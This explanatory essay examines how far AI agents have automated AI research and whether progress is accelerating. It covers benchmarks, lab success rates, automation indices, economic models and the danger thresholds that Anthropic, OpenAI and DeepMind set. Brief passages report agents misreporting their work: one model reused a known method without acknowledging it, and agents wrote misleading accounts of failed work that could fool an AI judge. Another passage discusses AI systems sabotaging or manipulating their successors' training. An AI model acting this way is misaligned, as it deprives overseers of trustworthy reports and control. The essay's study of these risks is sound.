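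Epoch AI also tested what happened when a model already had access to the answer. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, though it didn't acknowledge this. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. In another run, Fable 5 received the paper's text. None of the three models matched SDPO's original score.

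The agents had trouble carrying out a good idea, not just choosing one. They struggled even when given the full text of a method that works, which is about as much direction as a researcher could give. Someone who knew SDPO well might have been able to tell Fable 5.1 whether its bad results came from the method or from a mistake in its code.

InnovationEval may make the agents look further behind human researchers than they are, because it compares them with SDPO, a published success. Many human projects with 3,000 GPU-hours would also produce nothing comparable. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If these limits also affected Epoch AI's test, Anthropic's own staff might get better results from a version without them. The limits can't explain Sol's low score.

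### Agents with supervisors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents in the shadow evaluations worked with hardly any supervision, so their failure doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim.

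OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at real tasks from its researchers. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

In a later update, OpenAI estimated how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's estimates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

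A simple calculation shows how much a few interventions could add. Suppose a job requires *n* decisions in a row. The agent gets each one right with probability *q*, and a researcher catches and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones in time. Then

chance of success = (*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*)ⁿ

With ten decisions and a *q* of 0.9, an agent without help (*c* = 0) succeeds 35% of the time. If a researcher catches 80% of the wrong decisions, the success rate rises to 82%, and about 57% of those successes include at least one correction. These inputs are invented, but the results are close to OpenAI's figures for four-to-eight-hour tasks, so supervision could plausibly more than double the success rate.

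The difference is larger for longer projects. On a project with thirty decisions, the same agent succeeds 4% of the time alone and 55% of the time with the researcher, who needs to correct it only two or three times. A test without help would therefore greatly underestimate what the agent can do under light supervision.

The calculation assumes that the researcher recognises a wrong decision when she sees one, that the agent follows her advice, and that mistakes are independent. The agents in the shadow evaluations repeatedly dismissed ideas on weak evidence, so correcting one such decision might not have prevented the next.

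The number of interventions is also an imperfect measure of how much help an agent needs. A researcher may interrupt an agent that would have recovered by itself, or miss one that needs help because she is running four at once. Fewer interventions can therefore mean that agents have improved or that people are paying less attention.

### Success as judged by Claude

Anthropic's 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 35%, because the two companies sort tasks differently. OpenAI sorts them by how long a person would need, while Anthropic's most open-ended group contains problems without a clear specification, such as the crashing training jobs that Claude fixed in about two hours. The questions in the shadow evaluations were open-ended in a much more demanding way, because the agent had to decide over several days what evidence would settle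 them. This probably explains why Claude did well by Anthropic's measure in May but badly in the shadow evaluations a few months later.

Staff also choose which tasks to give Claude. A sensible researcher does a task herself if she expects Claude to fail at it, so the 76% success rate partly reflects staff's judgement. If staff hand over harder tasks as Claude improves, the rate may stay the same and hide the improvement.

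Anthropic counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections, and another copy of Claude makes this decision. A lenient judge would inflate the result. Let *p* be the true success rate and *f* the share of failures that the judge wrongly passes. If the judge recognises every real success, then

measured rate = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Six months earlier the measured rate was 26%. The formula shows that *f* can't be higher than the measured rate, so it was at most 0.26 at that time. If it hasn't risen since, the true success rate in May was at least

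(0.76 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 68%

A judge that was equally lenient throughout therefore can't explain the increase, but one that became easier to fool could. Better models may write more convincing accounts of failed work, and current models do write misleading ones, as Epoch AI's agents did.

### Whether Claude can choose the next step

Agents would need less correction if they could recognise a wrong turn as well as a researcher does. Anthropic looked for signs of this ability in real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had followed a direction that led the work off course for a while. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal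 or the researcher's choice was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because the test only included moments when a researcher had chosen badly. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a tester looks only at the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will choose well in 90% of them and seem far better, even though the two are equally good. Anthropic says that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison and uses the researchers' choices as a fixed baseline for comparing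 models over time.

Knowing the outcome also biases the judge against the researchers. Some of their detours may have been reasonable choices that happened to fail, but a model that proposed something else would get credit for avoiding them even if its reasoning was no better.

An agent that does well in this test could still be useful as a second opinion, but only if its objections are reliable at other moments too. Suppose a researcher makes 100 decisions, ten of them bad. An agent that proposes something better in 64% of the bad cases could improve about six decisions. If it also proposes something worse in 36% of the other 90 cases, she will receive roughly 32 bad suggestions along with the six good ones. Telling them apart would take the same judgement that the agent was supposed to supply.

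### Automation levels

Epoch AI's automation scale measures how much of this human involvement remains. The table combines descriptions from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) with the arithmetic example above.

| Level | What AI does | In the arithmetic example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The researcher investigates alone |
| AL1 and AL2 | Gives more limited help than at AL3 | It explains an error message or writes a short script |
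| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of the task under close human direction | It runs each comparison that she asks for |
| AL4, "leads" | Does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | It investigates, and she corrects it once and reviews the result |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Does the whole task without a person | It notices the drop, finds the cause and changes the next training run |

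The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna from one researcher's prompt. This would probably count as AL4. The researcher chose the job and told Sol to verify the run, but Sol did most of the work in between.

Anthropic used this scale to build its R&D Automation Index. It collected about 15,000 July 2026 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned each kind a level.

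By August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% was at AL3 or above, which puts about two-thirds at AL3. None had reached AL5.

Part of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from dividing a gradual change into levels. Suppose a task counts as AL4 if it needs no more than one correction. If most tasks needed two corrections in February and one in August, the index would jump from almost nothing to most of the work, even though those tasks each needed only one fewer correction. Much of the work is at AL3, so further small improvements could move a lot more of it to AL4.

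The ratings also come from the same family of models that did the work, and the records may include Claude's reports on its own work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. A short message to an agent leaves much less of a record than hours of code and experiments, so a judge might overlook the researcher's five-minute correction in the arithmetic example and rate the job too high.

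### A speed-up before full automation

A test in which the agent gets no correction mainly measures full automation, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that research could speed up substantially before full automation is reached. In the arithmetic example, the agent would have failed alone, but it cut the researcher's work on a six-hour job to 45 minutes.

Anthropic's index and METR's October assessment of the company suggest that AI has already sped up research while people were still directing, correcting and reviewing the work. None of the measured work was at AL5 in August, yet METR found faster progress and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty.

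OpenAI's October survey also suggests that agents have become very valuable to research teams that still depend on people. It asked researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. The median answer to a separate question about their team's computing power was 30%. The headcount figure is not far below Clymer and colleagues' threshold of half of technical staff, but a stated preference about three months is much weaker evidence than a measured loss of productivity.

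Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI research could accelerate even if the kind of open-ended work they tested isn't fully automated. They also say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on such work. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, as a lab scales something up, sees what breaks, fixes it and tries again. If so, agents could speed up research a great deal even if they never learned to choose good problems. But if progress depends on occasional new ideas, better agents would mostly help a lab develop the ideas its staff already have. Anthropic concedes that new ideas have mattered, but says they arrive years apart.

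A defender of unaided tests could reply that nobody can credit a team's result to the model alone. A good supervisor can even make a weaker agent look stronger. Suppose one agent gets 90% of its decisions right and its supervisor catches 80% of the mistakes. By the earlier formula, they complete 82% of jobs that take ten decisions. Another agent gets only 80% of its decisions right, but its supervisor catches 95% of the mistakes, so they complete 90% of the same jobs. Someone who compared only the finished work would wrongly rank the second agent higher. Counting the corrections would show that its supervisor steps in more than twice as often.

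Differences between supervisors, like differences between labs, distort a ranking of models but matter less for finding out whether a lab is speeding up. A tester comparing models could give every agent the same amount of a researcher's time, repeat the test with different amounts, such as none, ten minutes and an hour a day, and report the success rate for each. The test with no help would be the usual unaided one, and the others would show how quickly the agent improves with help. The supervisors would still differ in skill. The tester could avoid this by giving every agent the same hints, written in advance, but these would probably help less than a colleague in a lab, because a good correction responds to the mistake an agent has just made.

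## From more work done to faster AI progress

Agents that finish more jobs with less help don't necessarily speed up AI progress. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents nearly quadrupled between early July and late August. But a large training run may still take as long as it did before.

### The work that agents don't speed up

Amdahl's law, which limited the team with the eight-day training run to a speed-up of 1.11, also limits a lab that has automated far more. If agents make 80% of the work ten times as fast, then

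acceleration = 1 / ((1 − 0.8) + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

Even infinitely fast agents couldn't give this lab an acceleration above 5 while the other 20% of the work takes as long as ever. At an acceleration of 3.6, that 20% takes up 71% of the time. Giving agents half of the remaining work would now raise the acceleration to 5.3, whereas making them ten times faster at the work they already do would raise it to only 4.8.

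The 80% in this example is a share of research time, whereas Anthropic's figure of more than 80% is a share of merged code. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of a research cycle and agents do four-fifths of it ten times as fast. Then *p* is only 0.24, and research goes about 1.3 times as fast.

Anthropic has already run into this limit. As agents produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. Staff who work with the strongest models also produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Claude now does some of the reviewing, but someone still has to decide which ideas should get computing power.

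The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a blunter version of this point in June. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, he objected that the company had shown "just faster coding — entirely under human control", and that further progress would need new ideas. Amdahl's law supports him only if coding takes up a small part of the time. The law also doesn't account for how much a lab could gain by using its extra labour to get more from each experiment.

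### Why the same agents are worth more in a lab with more chips

A lab can partly make up for scarce chips with careful thought, for example by choosing its experiments better or testing ideas on smaller models. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function:

*Y* = [*a*·*L*ʳ + (1 − *a*)·*K*ʳ]^(1/*r*)

Here *Y* is research output, *L* is research labour from people and agents, *K* is experiment compute, and *a* is the weight of labour. The number *r* describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *r*). Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

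Suppose *a* is 0.5 and agents multiply a lab's research labour by ten. The table compares a lab that has one unit of experiment compute with a lab that has four.

| *r* | σ | Output with one unit of compute | Output with four units of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1 → 1.8 | 1.6 → 5.7 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 → 3.2 | 2 → 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 → 4.3 | 2.3 → 6.7 |

At *r* = −1, the same agents multiply output by 1.8 in the lab with less compute and by 3.6 in the lab with more. If the first lab also quadrupled its compute when it got the agents, its output would rise from 1 to 5.7.

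The lab with more compute gains more output in every row. But when labour and compute can easily replace each other, its relative speed-up is smaller than that of the lab with less compute (3.0 times against 4.3 at *r* = 0.5), because its chips already do some of what the extra labour could do. A test with very little experiment compute could therefore badly understate how much output agents would add in a large lab, especially if *r* is low.

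With one unit of compute and *r* = −1, the production function reduces to Amdahl's law, with *a* in place of *p* and *L* in place of *s*. The ceiling is then 2, however much labour the lab adds. At *r* = 0 or above, there is no ceiling.

This matters most for full automation. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports on a paper in which the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others warn that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. If labour grew a thousandfold and compute stayed the same, output would double at *r* = −1, rise 32-fold as *r* approaches 0, and rise 266-fold at *r* = 0.5. So two people who agree completely about what agents can do could still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion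 is possible.

### What labs' past spending suggests

The best-known attempt to estimate σ for AI research gave two incompatible answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for the years 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that a lab trying to keep its costs down will use more chips per person as chips get cheaper relative to wages, and that the size of this shift reveals σ:

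ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + σ·ln(*w*/*c*)

*K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *c* is the price of compute. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, research compute per staff member rises by a factor of 2^σ.

Their estimate was 2.58, which means labs would respond to such a fall in price by using six times as much compute per person. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes. With equal weights, ten times the labour would give 4.6 times the output.

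But labs may have bought more compute per person because their models grew, which made experiments large enough to be informative about a frontier model more expensive. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which research needs near-frontier experiments rather than raw compute. They measured the number of these experiments by dividing a lab's research compute by its training compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10.

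The estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in their model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, ten times the labour adds nothing unless the lab can also run more near-frontier experiments.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The data for the raw-compute version are somewhat better. But if that version were correct, the estimate shouldn't have changed when they accounted for the size of frontier models, and it changed completely.

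The near-frontier version has its own serious data problem. Labs rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research compute was one-third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant for a decade, which makes it very hard to learn what happens when that number changes.

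The assumed ratio may also be far off. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models. On that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, rather than the assumed third as much, though the two sources may define research compute differently. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but too few figures have been published to check whether it did. The analysis also uses only 27 observations, one per company per year, and its staff counts include people who don't do research.

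Whitfill and Wu show why σ matters so much for an explosion driven by software alone. In their model, the quality of algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

θ·*A*^φ·*F*^λ

*F* is research effort from labour and compute, and θ is a constant. A λ below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The number φ describes how past progress affects the next discovery. Suppose AI can fully replace human researchers and the lab's chips stay fixed. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers. If σ is above 1, explosive growth requires φ + λ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, a shortage of experiments caps *F*, and explosive growth requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 implausible because a fixed staff of human researchers could then also have caused an explosion.

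Newer models haven't settled the value of σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which gives a lab more AI research per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. But the model leaves out bottlenecks in experiment and training compute, so it can't help us choose between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

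Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would have to be very precise, because with equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% at *r* = −1 and by 46% at *r* = 0.5, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the two cases much better (1.8 times the output against 4.3), but most managers have never seen an increase close to that size.

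### Eight times the code, four times the output

Companies' own indicators mostly measure labour. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. Given this timing, AI very likely caused the increase.

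Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It adds that it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have little reason to inflate the count. But agents may write longer code than people would for the same job.

Figures from GitHub, which Anthropic also cites, show that such counts can greatly overstate productivity gains. Programmers and agents made about one billion commits (saved sets of code changes) there in 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year, but few people would conclude that the world's programmers had become fourteen times as productive.

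Anthropic's poll of its research staff comes closer to measuring useful work. In March 2026, it asked 130 of them how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI models. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out the dashboards and tidying-up that staff take on only because Claude makes them easy.

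Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR's first trial found that developers can believe AI is speeding them up while it slows them down. Staff also had to imagine working without any AI, which some hadn't done for a long time. One employee said they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

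Even if the answer is exactly right, it describes labour, not research output. If every researcher can prepare four times as many experiments, many of those experiments will wait in a queue for the same GPUs. With equal weights on labour and compute, and no extra compute, four times the labour raises research output by a factor of 1.6 at *r* = −1, 2 as *r* approaches 0, and 2.3 at *r* = 0.5, where a higher *r* means labour can more easily substitute for compute.

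### How much faster models improved

METR's October assessment, which found that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If this means 80% of the increase above the old rate, AI's contribution is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

On this reading, AI had not quite doubled the rate of progress. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the two ends of METR's confidence interval, so a doubling is well within the range, even before allowing for METR's uncertainty about the 80%.

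The answer also depends on the baseline, because AI was already helping before October 2025. If AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 by then, the total speedup would be 1.2 × 1.7, or slightly more than double. A danger threshold defined as a doubling therefore needs a stated baseline.

With equal weights and *r* = −1, the twelvefold productivity that Anthropic staff reported to METR would give 1.85 times the output, very close to 1.9. This match is probably a coincidence, and not good evidence that *r* is −1, because the twelvefold and 1.9 figures have different baselines. If AI had already doubled productivity before October 2025, labour has grown only sixfold since, and the same 1.9 would imply a value of *r* between −1 and 0. If staff exaggerate their gains, *r* would be higher still.

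Before METR's finding, sceptics could point to the lack of any visible acceleration. In May, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. In September, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that an intelligence explosion wasn't imminent. His case, as Noahpinion later summarised it in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, was that there was no sign yet that progress had accelerated, and that OpenAI's data showed AI could automate only short pieces of the research process.

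Naam's reading of OpenAI's data still has some support. In October, agents working alone failed at most four-to-eight-hour tasks, and most research projects last far longer than a day. But the agents' success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks had nearly tripled since March, so they are becoming able to handle longer pieces of work.

His point about the pace of progress looks weaker after METR's assessment, but it still has some force. METR used AECI, Anthropic's internal measure of capability, instead of the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Much of the data is also private, and Noahpinion notes that readers therefore have to guess how much of the report to believe.

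### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Naam also expects diminishing returns, with each gain in capability producing a smaller speed-up than the last and continued acceleration taking exponentially more compute and money. A single speed-up of 1.9 is compatible with this, because a lab could become about twice as fast and then stay at that pace.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether it would. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating even if labs stopped adding staff and chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. More efficient algorithms lead to more capable models, which increase research effort, which leads to more efficient algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities:

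strength = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement causes a larger one. If it is below 1, the effect dies out.

For the return to research, they compare how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown. Each roughly tripled every year, so the return is 1. For the effect of efficiency on capability, they use the historical link between training compute and ECI, which gives 6.5, or about 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least

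1/6.5 ≈ 15%

That is a demanding standard. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added

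4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56. The 9% is generous, because staff may exaggerate and because their labour is only one input to research. If quadrupling labour only doubles research output, each point adds about 4% and the strength falls to 0.28.

On the other hand, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. Reported productivity rose from 4 times in Anthropic's March poll to 12 times in METR's October assessment. If Anthropic's models gained seven ECI points or fewer in that time, each point added more than 15%. The two surveys differ too much for a firm conclusion, but they show how quickly the result could change.

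The threshold is uncertain as well. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but that estimate covers only pre-training. They also list an estimate of tenfold annual growth for the whole training process. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the same 9% would exceed. But research effort may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. In a July note about the work, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

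A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up research a great deal. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

With a strength of 0.28, the total is 1.4. An acceleration of 1.7 from AI would fall between the two, so METR's result is compatible with a strength below 1.

Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.8 times as strong, or 3.6 times with the lower estimate. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

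The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion also summarises, share his concern about diminishing returns. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a similar pattern in model training, where tenfold increases in compute may take reliability from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. According to the same essay, optimists reply that many ways remain to use compute more efficiently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put these efficiency gains at about fourfold a year with people driving the research.

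Agents may also speed up only some of these improvements. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. The total compute needed falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and further work on the same process can never bring this above 2. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then stalls. They think agents will help most where checking a result takes few resources, as with making a model run faster, and least with new model designs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) also cites several observers who think agents working alone find only the easiest improvements.

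Each round of a loop takes time, even if the loop's strength is above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that growth can't head towards infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero. If every round needs a new training run that lasts months, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it wouldn't head towards infinity at a fixed date.

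### What experts disagree about

METR (2025) reported forecasts for a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite a median 20% chance by 2029 from experts and 8% from superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. METR also asked how likely the acceleration would be if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts then considered it more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical, so better evidence about what agents can do wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

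Toner and colleagues found something similar at their workshop. Participants kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed:

| Picture | What happens to the work | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Agents take over an ever larger share, and any bottlenecks soon give way | Gains of perhaps 20% grow to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times |
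| Fizzle | Agents take over an ever larger share, but the resulting research yields too little to drive the next round | Capabilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks, such as devising new research programmes, stay with people | The pace stays manageable |
| Expanding pie | People keep finding new kinds of necessary work that agents can't yet do | Progress may be very fast, with people still at the centre |

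A modest speed-up fits all four pictures, and each side can explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a sudden improvement once these were fixed. A rising share of automated tasks may mean that the rest will be automated too, or only that agents are finishing the tasks that were easiest to specify and check.

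The reaction to METR's assessment of Anthropic followed this pattern. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that prominent forecasters brought their predictions forward, but complains that they should have done so months earlier, when the labs described their own pace of work. He also warns that past measurements are noisy and that small differences in acceleration lead to very different predicted dates.

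Some observations could still help distinguish between the pictures. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep moving to new kinds of work as agents take over the old ones, which would favour the expanding pie. They also suggest tracking how much compute a lab needs to train a model to a fixed quality. If that amount falls faster and faster while the lab's research compute and staff stay about the same, the explosion picture becomes more likely. If agents do more of the work but the rate of improvement levels off, fizzle or Amdahl's law fits better. Telling those two apart would require finding out whether the lab is waiting for people and machines or is running plenty of experiments that find little.

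Spending offers another test. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab divides its budget sensibly, the effect of one ECI point on research effort is roughly

γ × share of research spending that goes to running agents

where γ describes how much more capable models are worth compared with more copies of the same model. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a lab would have to spend about half of its research budget on running agents to reach the 15% threshold.

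No lab has published that share. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI's statement doesn't show whether it had reached 5% or 50%.

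## How companies define and test for dangerous levels

A lab has to decide how closely to guard its models without knowing whether research will keep accelerating. The largest labs set danger thresholds, which are capability levels at which their safety policies call for stronger safeguards. Most of their thresholds for AI research refer to the lab's own staff or pace of progress, so they already use conditions inside the lab as the baseline. But the companies have often relied on evidence about something else to check whether a model has reached these thresholds.

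### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets a threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which probably suits current models and is easier to judge. A model can cross the threshold by substitution or by acceleration.

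Substitution means that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. If those people cost $400 million a year, a system that did all their work for $2 billion would count.

Acceleration means that overall AI capability improves at least twice as fast as it would have without much help from AI. Anthropic compares the current rate with two others:

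*R* ≥ 2 × max(*R*ₑ, *R*_f)

*R* is the rate that Anthropic observes or expects, *R*ₑ is the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and *R*_f is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Suppose a capability index once rose by 12 points a year over three model generations without such help, and Anthropic would expect 10 points this year without it. The threshold is then 24 points, so a rise of 20 wouldn't be enough. Automated research must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

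In Anthropic's example of a doubling, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows ninefold. A year at double the rate would multiply it by 9², or 81. Anthropic stresses that doubling the rate isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

As with Clymer and colleagues' threshold for internal research, no sandbox score could settle either question.

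Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that might commit sabotage. Whether a system meets it depends on how heavily people rely on the system, what sensitive assets it can access, and how well it can act alone and deceive. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems widely used inside major AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of their successors. So the same model could cross the threshold when a lab uses it internally but not when a customer uses it.

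### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with their work in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months.

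A good enough sandbox test could detect a superhuman research agent, but OpenAI can judge the other conditions only by looking at its own researchers and progress.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up is too permissive, given that Anthropic's is a doubling. It adds that OpenAI hasn't specified what counts as a generation of improvement, how to compare releases, or the number of months.

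These gaps could delay a warning. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make 15 months' worth of progress at its 2024 pace before it could confirm the speed-up. Anthropic's threshold can apply earlier, because it includes a doubling that the company expects but hasn't yet observed.

The same essay proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's estimate of a model's time horizon passes two months, and that an independent body do the evaluation. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Outsiders could check this standard more easily. But METR measures time horizons with closed software tasks, so the proposal would replace a standard about conditions inside OpenAI with one about performance in a sandbox. It would also need tasks that take people two months, and paying one engineer on $300,000 a year to try fifty of them would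 cost $2.5 million.

OpenAI may soon change the wording of its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting it in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which date from 2023. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 still uses the terms High and Critical.

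### Google DeepMind, and how the thresholds compare with the evidence

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 similarly has one level for models that could fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Another level covers models that have already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The February 2025 version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of such a speed-up.

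The table compares the thresholds with evidence the companies have used.

| Threshold | Does it assume the internal baseline? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: substitution | Yes, through its own research staff and their cost | In February 2026, mainly a staff survey about replacing an entry-level researcher |
| Anthropic: acceleration | Yes, through the pace of progress | Internal monitoring of how fast models improve |
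| OpenAI: High | Yes, through its own researchers in 2024 | Tests, some of them built from its own code and bugs |
| OpenAI: Critical | Partly, since "superhuman" names no setting | No separate section of tests in the November 2026 card |
| Google DeepMind: automation | Yes, through research teams at Google | RE-Bench, for Gemini 2.5 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Yes, through the pace of progress | RE-Bench, for Gemini 2.5 in 2025 |

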